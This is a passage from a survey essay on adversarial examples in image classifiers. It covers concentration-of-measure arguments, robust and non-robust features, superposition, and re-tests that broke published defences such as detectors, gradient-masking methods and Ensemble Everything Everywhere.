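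The theorem is also weak for the standard problem, which limits the change to each colour value, not the total distance. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees nothing about such attackers unless the allowed change is close to the full range of a colour value or the class takes up very little of the cube. This weakness comes from the cube itself rather than from a flaw in their proof. For example, a classifier might check only whether one particular colour value is above one half. If pictures are spread evenly over the cube, an attacker limited to 8/255 per value can change the classifier's answer only when that value is within 8/255 of one half, which leaves about 94% of pictures safe.

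### Objections

Bubeck and colleagues replied that the two spheres are easy to separate robustly. A classifier only has to measure the length of the input and compare it with 1.15, and no change shorter than 0.15 to a point on either sphere can alter its answer. (The trained network's errors were on average slightly more than 0.15 away, but Gilmer and colleagues counted only errors on the spheres, and the length rule makes no errors there.) The theorem for spheres shows that a few errors lead to widespread vulnerability, but it doesn't show that a classifier must make any.

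Gilmer and colleagues' own experiments support this objection. They also trained a simpler network that squares its hidden values, so that its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here *z* is the input after a rotation, and the 500 coefficients α<sub>*i*</sub> depend on the network's parameters. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 were in this range, so no adversarial examples existed on either sphere. Most of the coefficients were outside the range when the network was trained on only one million points, yet it still made no errors on 20 million random points. The effects of the wrong coefficients cancelled out on a typical point, but an attacker can choose a point where they don't.

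In another run, they started the network from a perfect solution. Further training lowered its average loss but raised its worst-case loss, and within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples. The network could represent a robust classifier, so the failures came from too little data and from a training objective that rewards average performance.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that finds a robust classifier for the spheres from training data, without being programmed to measure length. The method links points that are less than about 1.42 apart. In high dimensions, almost all pairs of random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, so these points form one tightly linked group. Points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and remain isolated. The method then assigns one value to nearly all of the inner sphere and a different value to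 nearly all of the outer sphere.

Another objection is to the assumption of a smooth generator. Because people recognise most attacked pictures, Bubeck and colleagues suspect that any generator that could produce real photographs would need a very large Lipschitz constant, which would make the theorem's guarantee too weak to matter. Fawzi and colleagues accept this reasoning. Their theorem covers every way of labelling pictures, including human judgement, so if a smooth generator with many independent inputs described natural images, small changes would fool people too. If people are robust to such changes, any generator that describes natural images must be less smooth or have fewer independent inputs.

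Shafahi and colleagues themselves doubted that the number of dimensions is what matters. They considered enlarging MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions, but they proved that the Euclidean distance needed to fool every possible classifier only doubles. The Euclidean norm of every picture also doubles, so in relative terms the larger pictures are neither easier nor harder to defend. Ordinary networks nevertheless became far easier to fool on the larger pictures, which they attributed to weak training. With adversarial training, the required distance roughly doubled at each enlargement, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier.

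They then compared MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference to image complexity, because photographs vary in more ways than digits and so are less densely packed. If they are right, CIFAR-10 has a lower robustness ceiling than MNIST, but their experiment compared trained networks and couldn't measure either ceiling.

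### Measuring the limit on real pictures

The concentration theorem also suggests a way to measure how robust a classifier could be on a given data set. Researchers look for a region that holds a chosen share of the pictures, such as 5%, and adds as few others as possible when expanded by the attacker's budget. A classifier that was wrong everywhere in this region and nowhere else would be the most robust one with that error rate.

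In a first attempt on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a region that held 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away from a random digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away on average, so geometry allowed a large improvement.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* and proved that an exact search of this kind would converge to the true limit, given enough pictures and complex enough regions. For attackers who can change each colour value by a limited amount, they drew boxes around dense clusters of similar pictures and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, a region holding 5.9% of the test pictures grew to 18.1% when each colour value could change by up to 8/255.

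Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better regions with a simpler shape. They cut the space in two with a flat boundary and took the smaller side as the error region. They looked for a direction for the cut along which pictures differ a lot, so that an attacker's small change would move only a few of them across the boundary. With such changes allowed, their region on CIFAR-10 grew from 5.2% to just 6.3%.

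They also tested both methods on Gaussian data, where the answer is known. A region holding 5% of the data must hold at least about 26% after it grows. Their method estimated this minimum at 26.4% and the older one at 89.8%, so the 2019 estimates were probably far too pessimistic.

The table compares these ceilings with the robust accuracy of trained models. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

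| Data set | Estimate | Error rate on unaltered pictures | Estimated ceiling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2019 | 1.35% | 91.7% | 89.3% (2017) |
| MNIST | 2021 | 1.25% | 98.25% | 89.3% (2017) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 14.2% | 70.8% | 47.0% (2017) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 5.9% | 81.9% | 73.7% (2024) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 5.2% | 93.7% | 73.7% (2024) |

The 2017 models are those of Mądry and colleagues. Later attacks lowered the 47.0% to 44%. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues thought the MNIST model was already close to its limit, but the 2021 estimate suggests the model could still have improved by nine points.

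Apart from sampling error, these estimates can only be too low, because searching more kinds of region might find a better one. But they are upper limits for a classifier defined by its errors, and nobody knows how to train such a classifier. Prescott and colleagues say that it may or may not be learnable.

The hypothetical classifier may also get many easy pictures wrong, because a flat cut defines its error region. Real networks mostly fail on ambiguous pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore considered only error regions whose pictures have labels about as uncertain as those of the pictures leading models get wrong. This lowered the estimated ceiling for CIFAR-10 in every setting tested, including one where concentration alone gave a ceiling of about 90%. Part of the gap between trained models and the earlier ceilings may therefore reflect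 pictures that are hard to label.

### The 2026 study of input dimensionality

CIFAR-10 and MNIST pictures are tiny, and they differ in subject matter as well as in number of dimensions. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues separated the two by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels (about 12,000 to 480,000 dimensions). They used three sets of pictures, which were photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to the generator that made them. For each set and size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways, including adversarial training, for a total of 192 networks.

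They then measured the smallest average change per colour value that fooled a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table gives this change for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. It converts their mean squared errors into colour levels.

| Pictures | 64×64 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels |
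| AI-generated | 2.2 levels | 0.5 levels |

Larger images were consistently easier to attack, even when the attacker had to make the network give one particular wrong label. Doing so required changing the image more than causing any error did, but the difference shrank as the images got larger.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption about density to find out whether the inevitability theorems could explain the trend. They used a condition from Pal and colleagues (2023), who proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. A class is localised if almost all of it fits into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

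For each class, the 2026 study measured the smallest box that held all the pictures and had its sides aligned with the directions in which they vary most. For vegetable seeds, the typical side of the box was 0.45 at 32×32 pixels and 0.05 at 96×96, where 1 is the full range of a colour value. The other two sets showed the same pattern. The boxes may be somewhat too small, because the study had only a few hundred to a few thousand original pictures per class and added flipped, cropped and filtered copies to get more. But the boxes' volumes are so tiny that a moderate error would hardly matter.

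With classes this dense, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee that small changes can produce adversarial examples. Even for the least localised of these figures, the formula requires an average change of about half the full range of every colour value, enough to turn any picture plain grey. The actual attacks needed changes of a few levels at most.

The theorems don't apply to localised classes, so they can't show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could each fill a tiny volume and still lie right beside each other. The classes must also be far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images. They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks.

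Geometry alone probably can't explain why trained networks become more fragile as resolution rises, because a classifier can always shrink a large picture before classifying it. If it shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, the attacker's average change per colour value (measured as in the table) is no larger in the small picture than in the large one. A 400×400 classifier built this way would therefore be at least as hard to fool as the 64×64 network inside it. It would lose any accuracy that depends on fine detail, which could be a lot for a task such as recognising which AI system made a picture. So the best achievable robustness per pixel doesn't fall as resolution rises, and trained networks may become more fragile because they come to rely on the extra detail.

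### How much of the gap geometry explains

The best CIFAR-10 models classify about 94% of unaltered pictures correctly and about 74% under attack, a loss of 20 points. By the 2021 estimate, concentration forces a classifier with a similar error rate to lose only about one point. By the looser 2019 estimate, concentration could account for up to 12 points, but the Gaussian test is a good reason to prefer the 2021 estimate. Up to seven more points come from attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels, which the concentration estimates don't count as errors. That leaves roughly 12 of the 20 points for other causes.

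Concentration of measure on this benchmark therefore gives little support to the strongest version of intrinsic hardness, in which no robust classifier exists. The weaker versions could still be true, because a robust classifier can exist and still need more data or computation than anyone has. In the two-spheres problem, for example, a perfect rule can be written in one line, but a network that could represent the rule failed to learn it from a million training points and learned it from 50 million.

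## Whether accurate models must rely on fragile features

Geometry explains little of the gap between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another possible cause is that classifiers rely on fragile patterns. A photograph may contain faint patterns that usually go with the label "frog" but an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. If the highest accuracy depends on such patterns, every highly accurate model will be fragile, which would be a form of intrinsic hardness. If the patterns are only a shortcut, a different kind of training could avoid them with little loss of accuracy.

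### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise for a task with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. They define a feature *f* as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal looks. They scale each feature so that it averages 0 and has a variance of 1, and then compute two averages:

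$$\text{usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right], \qquad \text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \; y\,f(x+\delta)\right]$$

A feature is useful if its product with the label, averaged over all pictures, is positive, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has changed every picture, within the budget, to push the feature as far as possible towards the wrong class. It is non-robust if the average becomes negative. For example, if an attacker can shift any feature by 0.5, a feature with an average of 0.8 drops to 0.3 and is robust, while one with an average of 0.2 drops to −0.3 and now tends to point to the wrong class.

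Ordinary training favors any useful feature, robust or non-robust, because using it lowers the loss. Adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features because they raise the loss on attacked images.

### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which little else could predict the label:

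1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every dog becomes a frog.
3. Change the picture slightly, using projected gradient descent, until the network assigns it to the target class. The change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, less than a third of the length of a change of 8/255 to every colour value.
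4. Label the altered picture with the target class. To a person, it looks like an ordinary picture of a dog with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

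| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is more striking, because a network that learned from what people see in the pictures would call every dog a frog and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come mainly from the tiny changes, which contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of frogs. When the team made the changes with an adversarially trained network instead, models trained on those pictures did poorly on the ordinary test set.

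The same idea may explain why attacks on one network often fool another. The team trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also, after normal training, the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original network. One would expect this if different networks learn the same fragile features.

### A dataset stripped of fragile features

A companion experiment removed the fragile features instead. The team ran each training picture through an adversarially trained network and recorded the values in the next-to-last layer, on which the network bases its answer. They then altered a different, randomly chosen picture until it produced nearly the same values, and gave it the training picture's label. The altered picture contains what the robust network uses, but the rest of it comes from the random picture and so shouldn't predict the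 label.

They then trained a network on the new pictures in the ordinary way. The budgets in the table are Euclidean distances.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, stripped pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

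Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when only the pictures were changed, so the fragility of ordinary models comes at least partly from the data. But the ten-point loss of clean accuracy overstates how much the fragile features contributed to accuracy. The adversarially trained network was more accurate and more robust than the one trained on the altered pictures, so the stripping must also have removed or distorted useful robust features.

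### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Neither experiment shows that an accurate model *needs* fragile features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which it does. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

- **One reliable feature**, which equals *y* with probability 0.95 and −*y* otherwise.
- ***d* weak features**, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1, where η is small.

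With *d* = 3,072 and η = 3/√*d*, or about 0.054, a single weak feature has the right sign only slightly more than half the time. The average of all of them has the right sign more than 99% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels. A classifier that uses only this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the reliable feature.

A change of up to 2η, or about 0.11, per feature is far too small for an attacker to flip the reliable feature from +1 to −1. But the attacker can subtract 2η*y* from every weak feature, which moves its mean from η*y* to −η*y* and makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class.

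The limit on robust accuracy follows from counting how often the two kinds of feature point to the same class.

| What the features indicate | Unaltered examples | Attacked examples |
|---|---|---|
| The same class | 95% of examples; that class is right | 5% of examples; that class is wrong |
| Different classes | 5% of examples; the weak features are right | 95% of examples; the reliable feature is right |

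The classifier can't tell whether an example with conflicting features is one of the unaltered 5% or one of the attacked 95%. Suppose it follows the reliable feature on a share *s* of conflicting examples. This adds 0.05 × *s* to its error rate on unaltered data, so *s* can be at most 0.2 if clean accuracy is to reach 99%. Under attack, the classifier is then right on at most 20% of the conflicting examples, for a robust accuracy of 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. It could gain some robust accuracy by answering against both kinds of feature when they agree, but this would lower clean accuracy by far more than it raised robust accuracy.

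In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's clean error is at most *e*, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\; e$$

For *p* = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy therefore has at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy the limit rises to 95%, which a classifier reaches by using the reliable feature alone. More data can't help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly.

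On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues found that a network's clean accuracy fell as the adversarial training budget grew, which matches the example's prediction. Accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training, 89.6% after adversarial training with a budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. With very few training examples, though, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits.

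The benchmark also differs from the example in how much accuracy robust models lose under attack. In the example, a classifier that doesn't use the weak features scores 95% with or without an attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 models have given up some clean accuracy and still lose about 20 points under attack. The example could explain the loss of clean accuracy, but not the 20-point drop.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

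The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies to the relabelling experiment in August 2019. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that have nothing to do with useful features. They fool one network but don't transfer to others. Training on a relabelled set of them doesn't produce a good classifier, so the changes contain nothing that helps to recognise ordinary pictures.

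Ilyas and colleagues accepted this result but replied that models will stay vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training does nothing to discourage their use. Both points can be true, but removing a useful feature may reduce accuracy, while fixing a bug of this kind should not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes the bugs as blind spots of a particular set of network weights.

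The random version of the relabelling experiment may also be flawed, because the new network might learn from faint traces of robust features in the small changes, such as a slight outline of the target animal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 points of the network's 88% accuracy. This matters less for the version with fixed targets, where the visible robust features point to the wrong class and should mislead the network.

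The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is also loose enough to include features that are useful only because they contain a robust one. Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh with observing that adding a useless, easily changed quantity to a robust feature can produce such a feature. An attacker could then reverse the combined feature by changing only the useless quantity. Ilyas and colleagues answer that a network trained only on such changes would have learned nothing about real pictures, but their network did learn something about them.

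### Whether real classes are far enough apart

In the example with one reliable feature, an attacker can make members of one class look like members of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether this is possible with real pictures. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single colour value.

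| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy pictures. On CIFAR-10, 0.212 is 54 colour levels, so any two training pictures of different classes differ by at least 54 levels in at least one colour value, while an attacker can change each value by at most eight.

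Giving each image the label of the nearest of these pictures is then both accurate and robust on them. An attacked cat is at most 8 levels from the original cat and at least 54 − 8 = 46 levels from every picture of another class, so the rule still labels it "cat". Yang and colleagues proved more generally that if the distance between classes is at least twice the budget, some classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy. They concluded that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification.

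The measurements don't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the task with one reliable feature and 3,072 weak ones. With so many features, even the closest pair from opposite classes would probably differ by almost 4 in some feature, about 35 times the attacker's budget. The sample would easily pass the same test, yet on new examples a classifier with 99% clean accuracy could have at most 19% robust accuracy. So a finite set of pictures can be well separated even when the full distribution is not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution unless we assume the pictures represent it well.

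Their training experiments are better evidence. Their networks overfitted on CIFAR-10, as earlier adversarially trained networks had, with a robust accuracy of about 93% on training pictures but only 43.5% on test pictures. They then added dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. With one setting of TRADES, dropout raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy. On SVHN, with another setting, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The attack had only ten steps, so the robust accuracy figures are probably too high, but both kinds of accuracy improved together, which couldn't happen if the original models had already made the best possible trade-off between them.

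### Superposition

More recent work looks for the source of fragility in how networks store features. A layer with 20 values can represent 20 features without overlap by giving each its own direction, at right angles to the others. Networks can represent many more features than that if the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. When a network reads the strength of feature *j*, it then gets

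$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i* and *v<sub>i</sub>* is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. An ordinary picture activates few features, so the interference is small. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, with signs chosen so that their contributions add up. If 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target and a strength of 0.1, they raise the reading by 1.

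Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both the vulnerability and the number of features stored.

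Their evidence from image classifiers is less direct, because nobody can yet measure superposition in them. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. These reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which may mean that those networks had less superposition. In an ordinary network, a multi-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

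Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. In their view, the attack activates combinations of features that are useful in themselves but interfere with one another, and the new network learns from these combinations. Fragility would then depend on the network as well as the picture. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues similarly argue that a feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

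They tested this on an artificial task in which the correct answer after any change is known. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps. When it had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attacks failed, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct one.

With real pictures, the result depended heavily on how narrow the network was. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of CIFAR-10 classifiers. They then compared how attacks changed the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from the overlap between classes. With a two-dimensional layer the correlation was 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7% accurate on unaltered pictures. With ten dimensions, one per class, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.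 Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have hundreds of dimensions at this point and are still easy to fool, so overlap between classes in the final layer is unlikely to be the main reason. Earlier layers may store far more features than they have dimensions, but the experiment didn't measure those. Stevinson and colleagues say only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and that other causes exist.

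*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts in a small network. The data had 30 strong features, scaled up by a factor of 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down by a factor of 5. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. But the set-up makes this result likely, because the attacker's budget was large compared with the weak features. It was a tenth of the average input's length, which the strong features dominate, or about 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could change any weak feature by several times its maximum value.

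Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is unavoidable, because a robust network would have to store fewer features. This would limit a network of a given size, but a larger one could store the same features with less overlap. Some of the overlap may also be unnecessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes small networks in which several features share a neuron even though each could have had its own. Random initial weights placed the features together, and training never separated them. Removing such sharing shouldn't reduce accuracy.

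### How much accuracy robust models lose

Bunzel's benchmark, VanillaBench, measures how much clean accuracy 186 robust models lose. It compares each model with the best ordinary classifier and with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Against the best ordinary classifier | Against a similar design |
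|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The comparison with similar designs is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers also have better designs and often much more training data. Only two of the robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. The loss is larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. This fits the idea that finer distinctions depend more on fragile features, but each class also has a tenth as many training images, which could produce the same pattern.

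These averages include many old models. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network by about eight points, but the loss has shrunk since. The most robust model in Bunzel's study has a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Bunzel's ordinary counterpart to a slightly smaller network of the same family reaches 95.34%, which suggests a loss of about two points. This is probably an underestimate, because the robust model was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images and the ordinary one was not. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues reached 96.4% with ordinary training and extra photographs, which would put the loss at about three points.

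### Required by the data or rewarded by training

The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that photographs contain useful fragile features and that ordinary training picks them up, but much weaker evidence that accurate models must rely on them. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task with the same kind of fragile features in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds that classifier, while ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

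Past benchmark results suggest that CIFAR-10 is closer to this task than to the one with an unavoidable trade-off. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy rose by about 30 points, while the clean accuracy of the most robust models rose by about six. If the early models had been at the limit of a trade-off, improving one would have lowered the other. A trade-off may still exist closer to 100%, where the last few points of clean accuracy could depend on patterns that people can't see. That would be intrinsic hardness, but on CIFAR-10 it would account for at most a few points of clean accuracy.

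Fragile features also give little support to the view that effort was misdirected. Adversarial training removes the reward for using them, and researchers had that method in its modern form two years before the relabelling experiment. The harder problem is that the features a network learns in their place often fail on new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data. On this evidence, most of the remaining gap is due more to the amount of data current methods need than to a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

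## Published defences that failed when re-tested

Since 2017, researchers have re-tested dozens of published defences against adversarial examples and found that most gave little or no protection. These failures are the best-known argument for misdirected effort, because many of the defences failed through mistakes that earlier papers had already described. But if very few ideas for a defence can work, most published defences will be broken even if researchers test their ideas fairly well.

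### Ten detectors

By 2017, most attempts to make networks classify altered pictures correctly had failed, so several teams tried to detect and reject such pictures instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection.

Grosse and colleagues trained a network with an extra class for altered pictures. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about the extra class. Carlini and Wagner then took the extra class into account, searching for changes that would make the network choose a particular wrong digit instead of the extra class. Their attack worked every time, with changes on average only 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

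The detectors had learned to recognise signs of particular attacks, which an attacker who knew about a detector could avoid. Against such an attacker, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as digits. Six did much worse than their designers believed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them, so testing with a stronger general-purpose attack would have exposed their weakness.

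### Gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on gradient masking.

Gradient masking means that the gradient, which most attacks follow, no longer leads to the pictures that fool the model. Suppose a classifier first rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth. A very small change usually leaves the rounded picture the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can still push about 63% of values across a rounding boundary if the values are evenly spread. Each of those values then jumps by 0.1, more than three times the attacker's change,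 so rounding makes the pictures that fool the model harder to find but doesn't remove them.

Athalye and colleagues described three causes and a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps such as rounding, which make the gradient zero or wrong. The attacker runs the picture through the step as usual but computes the gradient as if a smooth step had taken its place.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that alter the picture or the network at random, so that a gradient computed for one random choice misleads for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random choices.
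- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that process the picture through a very long chain of steps. The attacker searches only among pictures that the chain leaves unchanged, which removes the need to follow the gradient through it.

These remedies defeated six of the seven methods completely and one partially. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30% with a stronger attack, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The encoding had made the model less robust because the network had trained against the designers' weak attack and so never learned to resist a strong one.

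Gradient masking often leaves signs in a paper's own results. The table gives four of them, with a defence in which each appeared.

| Warning sign | Why the test must be too weak | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack | The many-step attack should be at least as strong | Sabre (2024) |
| An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access | The attacker with full access could use the same pictures | Thermometer encoding: 67% accuracy without access, 80% with it |
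| Accuracy stays high when the attacker may make huge changes | The attacker could turn every picture plain grey | Sabre: about 93% accuracy with a budget of half the colour range |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing | A 2019 generative classifier: below 50% on digits after a few thousand random tries |

### Thirteen defences whose designers had mostly tried to break them

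In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, including ten that had already been tested with an adaptive attack.

The *k*-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can switch many outputs on or off, which makes the loss change abruptly. The designers intended this to disrupt gradient attacks, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image to recover the overall slope of the loss, and robust accuracy fell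 to 0.16%.

Another defence flagged a picture as an attack if adding noise changed the classifier's scores in an unusual way, and it reportedly detected 71.4% of attacks. The team re-testing it altered pictures so that their scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and added a term to the attack's loss function to keep the scores steady under noise. The defence detected none of these altered pictures.

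The designers had often reused an adaptive attack made for a different defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search might not have fooled the model. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences, and concluded that the problem was how people tested them. In a separate 2020 essay, Carlini adds that designers had argued at length in their papers that their defences did more than make the gradient useless, and that in every case they were wrong.

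This is strong evidence that the mistakes were avoidable, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, with only one for each idea. The ICLR 2018 study, in which two of nine methods survived, is a better guide to that rate because it covered every eligible paper.

### One defence from claim to re-test

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes copies of the input image at several resolutions, adds noise to them, and takes a separate set of class scores from each of several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then adjusts the scores so that no single layer can dominate, and combines them by taking a middle-ranked score for each class instead of the average.

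The defence reportedly reached 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the record, without the heavy computation that adversarial training requires. There was reason to take the claim seriously, because the designers had tested the defence with AutoAttack, and because an attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced cat-like features, as happens with networks that really are robust.

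Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its official code, which gave a slightly weaker model than the best one in the original paper. They first tested the original attack on a classifier modified so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of pictures, so it was too weak to support the claim that the defence was robust.

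They then built a stronger attack in stages:

| Attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, aimed at a copy of the model that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the defence's random choices | 27.5% |
| Also using more averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

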